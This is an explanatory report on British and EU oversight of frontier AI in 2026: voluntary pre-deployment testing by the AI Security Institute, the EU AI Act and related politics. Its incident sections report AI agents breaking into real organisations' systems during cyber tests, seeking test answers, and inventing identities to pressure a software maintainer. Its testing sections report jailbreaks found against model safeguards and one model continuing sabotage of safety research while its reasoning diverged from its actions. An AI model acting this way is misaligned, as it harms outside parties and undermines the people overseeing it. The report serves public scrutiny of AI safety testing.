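# Oversight of frontier AI in the UK and the EU: voluntary testing and binding law after August 2026

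## Who oversees frontier AI in Britain and in the EU?

Frontier AI oversight is the work public authorities do to find out what the most capable AI models can do and to keep them from causing serious harm. In Britain, a government research body called the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models with the consent of the companies that build them, and no law obliges a company to take part. In the European Union, the EU AI Act puts legal duties on developers. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In an interview published by Reuters on 3 August, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

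### Frontier models and the reasons for testing them early

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Frontier models are foundation models, which *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) defines as models that learn from a large amount of data, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many other products. The same model can draft a letter or look for flaws in a company's network, whereas a spam filter does only one job. Developers also run these models as agents, which choose their own steps to complete a task set by a person, sometimes working for hours or days.

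Some of those abilities are dangerous if misused. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon despite its refusals. If they can do it, so can someone who means harm, and the developer would prefer to learn of the weakness from the testers.

These abilities are also growing quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase in a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. An assessment from the previous summer therefore describes much weaker models. Narayan also told MPs about a series of incidents over the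 summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and AISI had reported one of its own.

One reason to examine models before release is that some releases cannot be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, though it cannot undo harm already done. If the company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it cannot change or switch off the copies other people hold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department for the House of Commons, notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control.

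Developers test their own models and know them best, but they also have products to sell. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a second statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, on 12 October that government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. Ministers accept this argument for independent testing, but they have been much more cautious about whether the testing should rest on the law.

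### What "voluntary" means

Under a voluntary agreement, a company gives a public body access to a model without being legally required to. The company may refuse, offer less time than the testers want, or stop taking part. Refusal has legal consequences, such as a fine, if the company has a statutory duty to give access.

Two events in September 2026 put Britain's voluntary testing arrangement under strain. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. No British law required it to submit the model. Reports followed later that month that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted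 this as Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

This second interruption began when the White House asked the companies to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access returned after 17 days. So AISI depends on the goodwill of the developers and, at least some of the time, of the American government.

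Britain's voluntary access has still been broad. Narayan told Reuters in August that AISI saw almost every frontier model from Western companies before deployment, and that only the United States had comparable access. A statutory duty would also have limited reach, since most leading developers have their headquarters outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### Britain: existing regulators and a testing institute

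Britain has no AI statute and no AI regulator. It relies on the regulators it already had, each of which applies existing law in its own field. The Conservative government of Rishi Sunak set this out in a white paper in March 2023, which IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) summarises. The white paper gave regulators five principles to work from:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
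- fairness
- accountability
- contestability and redress

None of the white paper's five principles is binding. Ministers reasoned that regulators who already know a sector are better placed than a new body to judge AI in it. A year later, after consulting on the white paper, the government added that it would legislate only when "confident that it is the right thing to do".

A hospital that buys software to read scans deals with the medicines regulator about the software's safety and with the Information Commissioner's Office about patients' data. A bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority. The Competition and Markets Authority monitors the market for AI models, Ofcom enforces online safety law, and the Health and Safety Executive covers workplaces. None of them is responsible for examining a general-purpose model before its developer releases it, when it is not yet tied to any one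 sector.

Opinions on the sector approach differ mainly over what it leaves out. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises it as adaptable and grounded in context, but says that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise they need, and that frontier models may need something more centralised. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, was harsher in September 2026. It called the law "patchy and confused", found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and objected that developers can pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its evidence bears only indirectly on the dangers that AISI studies, although its point about coordination applies to those dangers too.

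Governments of both parties have kept Britain's sector-based approach. Labour promised a frontier AI bill in 2024 but had not introduced one by December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still described the system as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the only British public body that works mainly on frontier models. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of more than 25 territories, including China, the EU and the United States, signed a declaration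 there on developing frontier AI safely.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. SC Media UK lists his examples as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Quinn reported that the institute would also get a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office.

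Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded for a government research team. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, many of them from AI companies and universities. They test leading models before and after release, publish research, and advise ministers. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would take legislation. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a developer, delay a release or order a model off the market. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that under a voluntary system a company can keep a new model from the testers until after launch, or keep quiet about an incident, and that nobody has to act if the testers and the company disagree about how safe a model is. Even with full access, if AISI finds a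 serious fault and the developer decides to go ahead anyway, the institute can tell ministers, but they have no frontier AI law to use either.

Doubts about the institute's access to models arose almost from the start. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was worried the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley.

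### The EU: one regulation

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in all 27 member states. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and news reports that it "came into force" in August 2026 refer to one of these. On 2 August 2026 its transparency rules took effect, including a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine (TLT, 2026). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models the same day, and its AI Office supervises the developers of those models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have extra safety duties. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply. The Act does not apply in Britain, but a British company must follow it if it puts a model on the EU market.

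### Who holds which post in Britain

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and reorganised the government within days. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023 and which had housed AISI, and divided its work among other departments. The posts below matter most for frontier AI. The UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) is the source for all of them except the chair of the AI Taskforce, whom Narayan named in his October statement.

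| Post | Holder | Connection with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Andy Burnham | The AI Taskforce reports to him |
| Minister for the Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh | Heads the department that contains AISI |
| Minister for Artificial Intelligence | Kanishka Narayan | Works jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department |
| Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | Heads the business department, which took over science and innovation |
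| Chair of the AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance | Leads the government's wider work on AI; left his ministerial post in July |

Narayan was previously a junior minister responsible for AI at DSIT. He is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. He attends without being a full member, unlike Haigh and Reynolds, who head the two departments he works in.

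The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The institute's own page on the government website confirms this. Early accounts differed. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cited a co-founder of the Government Digital Service who placed AISI under a new unit at Number 10. The confusion is understandable because Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and put the AI Taskforce inside it. According to Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, the changes were to take practical effect from 21 July wherever possible.

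The government justified breaking up DSIT by arguing that technology runs through every part of the economy and should not have a department to itself. Ball worried that AI policy, now split several ways, might end up with no one responsible for it, and that it was unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. Events over the following months gave that worry some support. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a developer trying to work out what Britain intends would draw different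 conclusions from them.

Jade Leung, who had been both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, stepped back from the two full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

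### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the Bletchley summit and founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2025:** The government renames it the AI Security Institute.
- **20–21 July 2026:** Burnham becomes prime minister, appoints Narayan as AI minister and abolishes DSIT.
- **21 and 30 July 2026:** OpenAI, then Anthropic, disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.
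- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **3 August 2026:** Reuters publishes Narayan's remarks on regulating if voluntary testing falls short.
- **9 September 2026:** Jones reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.
- **24 September 2026:** Politico reports the White House request to hold new models back from AISI; access returns 17 days later.
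- **12 October 2026:** Narayan gives his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* at Imperial College London.
- **18 November 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes its report, naming ten gaps in Britain's framework.
- **6 December 2026:** Reynolds argues against a British AI law in a BBC interview.

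## What did the UK government say in August 2026, and what prompted it?

In an interview Reuters published on 3 August 2026, Kanishka Narayan defended the UK's voluntary system for testing AI models and left room for a law, without promising one. Narayan, previously the junior minister for AI, had held his new Cabinet-level post for about two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, which raised the question of whether Britain could keep relying on the companies' consent to examine such models.

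### The interview

Sandle, who reported the interview for Reuters, wrote in the opening that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing before deployment no longer proved sufficient to protect the public. Narayan's own words were less clear about the condition. He committed the government only to looking at regulation if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time" and if "it feels like regulation might be a way that helps us do that". By "that" he seems to have meant protecting the public, which he called the government's priority.

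Narayan also said he was focused on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". On this view, a voluntary agreement and a statutory duty are two ways to reach the same outcome. A law would add little if AISI already had every model it wanted. But the mechanism matters when a company refuses to provide one, and Narayan did not say in the published interview what would happen then.

Narayan's evidence that the voluntary system worked was AISI's early access to almost every Western frontier model, which he called "really, really unique", though the United States had it too. This access did not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry the business committee, or at least one Western model, which he did not name. He had said that outcomes were what counted, but access measures only what AISI gets to see, and he gave no example of a danger that testing had removed.

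He did not say what would count as a failure of voluntary testing. One company's refusal might be enough, or a fault that the testers missed, or it might take actual harm to the public. He also set no deadline for a review, published no draft law and did not describe the duties a law might contain. Without any of these, nobody could later show whether his condition had been met.

Narayan had already taken this position before any of the summer's disclosures. On 8 July, while still a junior minister, he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and pointed to the access AISI already had, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The incidents made the question urgent in August, but they do not seem to have changed his answer much.

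Narayan had sounded firmer in the Financial Times shortly after his promotion. According to the law firm TLT's summary, he said the government would use regulation to deal with "material risks" to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. The measures he hinted at were mostly industrial policy, such as preventing the sale of important AI companies to foreign buyers and favouring British hardware in public purchasing. "Regulation" in his summer interviews therefore did not always mean rules on testing models.

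### How the press reported it

Reuters' headline, that Britain was "open to AI regulation if voluntary safeguards fall short", was a fair summary. Other outlets made the position sound firmer. TLT told its clients that the minister had put frontier models "on notice". ITPro's *Reports* said that Britain was considering "strict" regulation and that Narayan had told Reuters it might "force testing before deployment". McCann (2026), in *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*, also wrote of regulation requiring tests, though he added that the government had announced no formal change. eWeek's headline said Britain was weighing statutory testing, but the article explained that ministers had not committed to it.

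Narayan may well have had compulsory testing in mind, given the subject of the conversation, but he did not mention it in the words Reuters quoted. He also did not say what companies had to do to avoid a law, as he would have in a warning.

The Reuters report also contained a common mistake about the EU, describing the AI Act as having come into force "on Sunday", the day before the interview appeared. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and only a further stage of it began to apply that Sunday. ITPro wrote more carefully that "aspects" of the Act had taken effect. Anyone who read only the Reuters version might think that Narayan was reacting to a new European law.

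### The incidents

Two disclosures came out before the interview, and three more within two days after it. All five concerned cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give a model a hacking challenge and leave it to work as an agent. Developers and public testers run these evaluations to find out how much a model could help an attacker.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

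OpenAI gave the dates in a later technical report. Its agents reached the public internet from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day. A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to odd activity in a run of the same evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

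The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model put harmful code on a public software registry, and the code ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

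Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, but Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, which dated from April, until late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Three different Claude models were responsible, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

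- Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack in all four of its runs after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, although Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner.

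Anthropic finds the newest model's conduct somewhat encouraging. But the three accidents happened in three different settings, so they are not a controlled comparison, as the company points out, and they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

AISI disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August, the day after the interview appeared. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which the institute tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks, over 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

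In the most serious sequence of events, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

AISI's figures support only limited conclusions. Mythos 5 carried out 43 of the 122 runs and went out of bounds in nine of them, about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not all independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions.

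AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days. AISI had general security monitoring, but nothing built to watch these tests as they ran. This happened inside the Cabinet Office, Narayan's own department, six days before Reuters published his praise of the institute's access. Reuters did not report whether he knew about it.

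Also on 4 August, OpenAI announced a second case, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations for AI developers, had found that OpenAI models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their test.

Meta was the next company to disclose an incident. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access during a test. Some accounts, including eWeek's, date the disclosure to 6 August. Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta's chief executive about the incident, gives the date on the disclosure as 5 August and names the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

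Irregular had also run the environments in Anthropic's three incidents. So three of the summer's five disclosures involved the same contractor, which makes the five weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than five unconnected failures would be.

### How the tests differed from normal use

None of this happened while a customer was using a product. Companies normally add classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity, to the models they offer to the public. Testers often switch these off to find out what a model could do if the filters failed. Internet access varied more from case to case.

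| Case | Did the testers intend internet access? | How the models got it | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No, apart from a controlled route for installing software | They exploited a previously unknown flaw | No production classifiers or automatic review |
| Anthropic, three organisations | No, and the prompt told the models they had none | Misconfiguration | No classifiers or the usual monitoring; safety training still in place |
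| AISI | Yes | AISI granted it | Developers' cyber classifiers off |
| OpenAI, second case | The two companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run | An open connection | Reduced |
| Meta | No | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Reduced |

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. AISI says nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has seen no clear indication of the same behaviour outside testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had tested the models with open internet access and disabled classifiers.

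Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* uses the disputed word "unprompted" in its headline. The word is accurate in the sense that nobody instructed the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had told them to stay off the internet or leave real people alone either. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. However, AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the set-up does not fully explain it. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

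Narayan gave the government's view in his statement to Parliament on 7 September, writing that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He added that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions, and that the risk therefore extended beyond those with weak defences. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that its models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. If both are right, the standards are too low.

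The incidents also bear less directly on Narayan's August condition than the coverage suggested, because he was talking about testing before deployment. OpenAI never planned to deploy the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered it. In AISI's case the voluntary arrangement did what ministers wanted, since the institute had the models and discovered something alarming about them. Containment failed at the companies, their contractor and the public tester. AISI drew the same lesson when it wrote that harm may come from capable agents inside research settings as well as from people misusing public models. eWeek noted a related difficulty in drafting a law, which would have to specify whether testing covers the model alone or the model working as an agent with tools and network access.

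Nearly all the detail about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for an outside review, although AISI had not settled the scope of its review when it published. ITPro reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, a British regulator, had told Reuters it was monitoring the hacking incidents and was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The office's remit is personal data, so it covers only part of what happened.

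### What the government said in September

The language changed in September. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 16 September 2026) quoted an unnamed government spokesperson as saying that Britain "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI develops. The "existing framework" is the whole body of law that Britain's sector regulators apply, which is much broader than the testing agreements Narayan had discussed with Reuters. In August he had treated the voluntary system as adequate until something changed, and the spokesperson was preparing people for the possibility of such a change.

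The two statements were close in substance. The spokesperson said that any new measures would rest on evidence and address identified risks, but did not name the risks or say what evidence would be enough. The government announced no bill. A week earlier, it had declined to support a backbencher's proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was instead "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

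On 16 September, MPs on the business committee wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation, trying to find out whether more was happening in private. Narayan replied a week later that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. In the same reply, he said the government was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration.

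Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, which was a more straightforward failure of the voluntary system than any of the summer's incidents. Narayan did not mention the release in his reply, although the news had been public for two weeks by then.

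## How does voluntary testing before release work in Britain?

Anthropic was free to release Mythos 5.1 without AISI because British pre-deployment testing depends on the developer's consent at every stage. A developer that agrees gives AISI one or more versions of its unreleased model. AISI tests them for days or weeks and reports back, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release. Some findings appear in the system card, a technical report that developers publish with a new model. These cards and AISI's own publications describe most of the process, but not the terms on which the companies take part.

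### Origins

The arrangement began as a political agreement, not legally binding, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, described the outcome as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute.

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The same month, Clark's committee, worried that the institute had been unable to get access to some models, asked the next government to name any company that had refused access and to report the company's reasons. Both accounts could be right, since the leading companies may have cooperated while others refused.

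At the Seoul summit, also in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level. Twenty-seven countries and the EU recognised at the summit that governments had a role in setting such thresholds, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The companies' commitments were also voluntary and did not oblige them to give AISI any models.

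Testing before release became more regular from late 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists joint evaluations with its American counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but he did not know whether it had evaluated all the first-generation models.

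### How a test proceeds

AISI published its fullest description of the process in October 2024. It presented parts of that description as an ideal it was still working towards, so the system cards are a better guide to what happens in practice.

AISI looks for models that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. It admits that this could miss other dangerous systems. AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. Some companies also have broader partnerships with the institute. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

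AISI designs its experiments and even drafts the report before it receives the model, because testing may start shortly before release, leaving little time to check the quality of the work.

AISI asks developers for access to two versions of each model. One is the version the public will use, with its safeguards on. The other is a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. AISI also asks to train the model further on particular tasks, meet the developer's own testers, and see the developer's internal results.

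AISI often receives a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point before release. It has considered doing most of its work on earlier checkpoints, which would give it more time. But the developer may keep changing the model after that, and AISI said in 2024 that it was still an open question how similar the tested and released versions had to be.

In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier lead to more intensive work at the next.

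| Tier | What AISI does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work as well, including new methods of attack and some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full testing by experts, sometimes with studies of human participants | Several weeks |

A model that caused concern at every level could therefore take a month or more to test. A developer in a hurry to release it may not want to wait that long.

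**Risks.** The main areas are these:

- *Cyber-attacks.* AISI gives the model short hacking tasks and longer exercises in "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks.
- *Chemical and biological weapons.* AISI puts questions to the model and grades the answers against criteria written by experts. It can also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search.
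- *Loss of control.* AISI looks at whether a model can act for long periods without supervision, and whether it works against the people using it.
- *Safeguards.* Experts try to get past the developer's protections, a practice known as red-teaming. A successful method is a "jailbreak", and one that works on most or all forbidden requests is a "universal jailbreak".

AISI has also studied effects on individuals and society, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

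AISI aims to give the developer its findings before release. The findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The findings do not include a pass or fail grade. In 2024 AISI thought the science was not developed enough for an outside test to certify that a system was safe, so the developer receives evidence and makes its own decision.

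Anthropic quotes AISI's conclusions at length in its system cards, while OpenAI summarises them. AISI also publishes some reports itself, including those on GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

Much else about the testing stays secret. AISI gives a code name to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and staff see only what they need for their role. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the model's name appears in square brackets throughout AISI's findings, probably because Anthropic substituted it for a code name. The public accounts also omit the terms that would matter most in a dispute: how much notice a developer must give, how long AISI may keep the model, and whether the company can edit or block what AISI publishes.

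Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed jailbreak would help attackers, and a developer that knew AISI's full methods could prepare its model for the tests. Neither reason applies to a notice period or a minimum testing time, and publishing those would let Parliament judge whether a company had kept its commitments.

### GPT-5.5, April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI received two versions before the release: a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused cyber tasks less often.

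GPT-5.5 completed 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. These were the best results AISI had recorded on that measure. But the margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap and the improvement is less certain than it appears.

AISI also runs a longer exercise that is easier to interpret. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network on its own once inside.

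The simulated network had none of the defensive tools that real companies often use, which made the attack easier. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's caution that the results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model.

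The safeguard test had more worrying results. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those made over several turns while the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

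The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that problem as being in the deployed version. If OpenAI's account is correct, the problem affected the copy given to AISI and not necessarily the product. Either way, AISI had found a serious weakness and could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it.

OpenAI reported that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it does not show whether AISI's method still worked.

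### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that pass many suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that AISI used different versions for different tests. The institute assessed hacking ability on early checkpoints, looked for misaligned behaviour in a pre-release checkpoint, and attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The hacking tests could therefore start before the safeguards were finished.

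Mythos 5 completed one of AISI's simulated company networks in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. It did not complete a harder version with some basic defences, though it regularly reached step 21 of 23, the furthest any model had got. It also failed on a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security after gaining entry, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems.

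AISI tested the safeguards in what it called a "compressed testing window". Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to finish long attacks. These were interim results, and testing was still going on when Anthropic released the model.

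AISI warned against comparing those few hours with the six hours for GPT-5.5 and concluding that Fable 5 was easier to break. AISI's testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test, and the time they took does not measure how strong one company's safeguards are compared with another's. The jailbreaks also achieved different things.

Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, is a better comparison. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts on very similar safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts had succeeded on individual tasks. Unlike AISI's testers, the participants could not easily automate their attacks. AISI's progress in a few days suggests that a smaller group of skilled people with better tools can find weaknesses that a large public contest misses.

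AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage safety research while assisting an AI researcher. The model did not do so unprompted. AISI then gave it records of work in which the sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would carry on. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of two other Claude models. In many of these cases, its written reasoning did not match what it then did.

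The test put Mythos 5 in a situation it might never meet in real use, so the result does not mean that the model would sabotage one research project in seven. AISI was unsure what the result implied for deployment, but it considered the increase noteworthy because a model that tends to continue bad behaviour is harder to correct once something has gone wrong.

The main evidence on biological weapons is Anthropic's own assessment. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The AISI findings in the system card cover cyber-attacks, safeguards and misalignment, so they provide little evidence on what was arguably the most borderline judgement.

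### Charlie Maynard's criticism

On 8 July, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards and had produced only interim results on the new Claude models (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He concluded that AISI could not test these models fully and that Britain was "completely reliant on the Americans to get it right".

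Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He pointed to the results in the system cards and offered to send the committee more detail on what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations". He did not respond to the points about the unverified safeguards or the short testing window.

The system cards support Narayan on the models' abilities, which AISI had tested in some depth. Maynard exaggerated earlier in the session when he said that AISI was not testing any of these models. But he was right about the safeguards, which are meant to stop ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities that AISI had measured. Narayan also told MPs that Britain got its first look at models "well before deployment". That fits AISI's early work on Mythos 5's hacking skills, but not its test of Fable 5's safeguards, which it had not finished by the release date.

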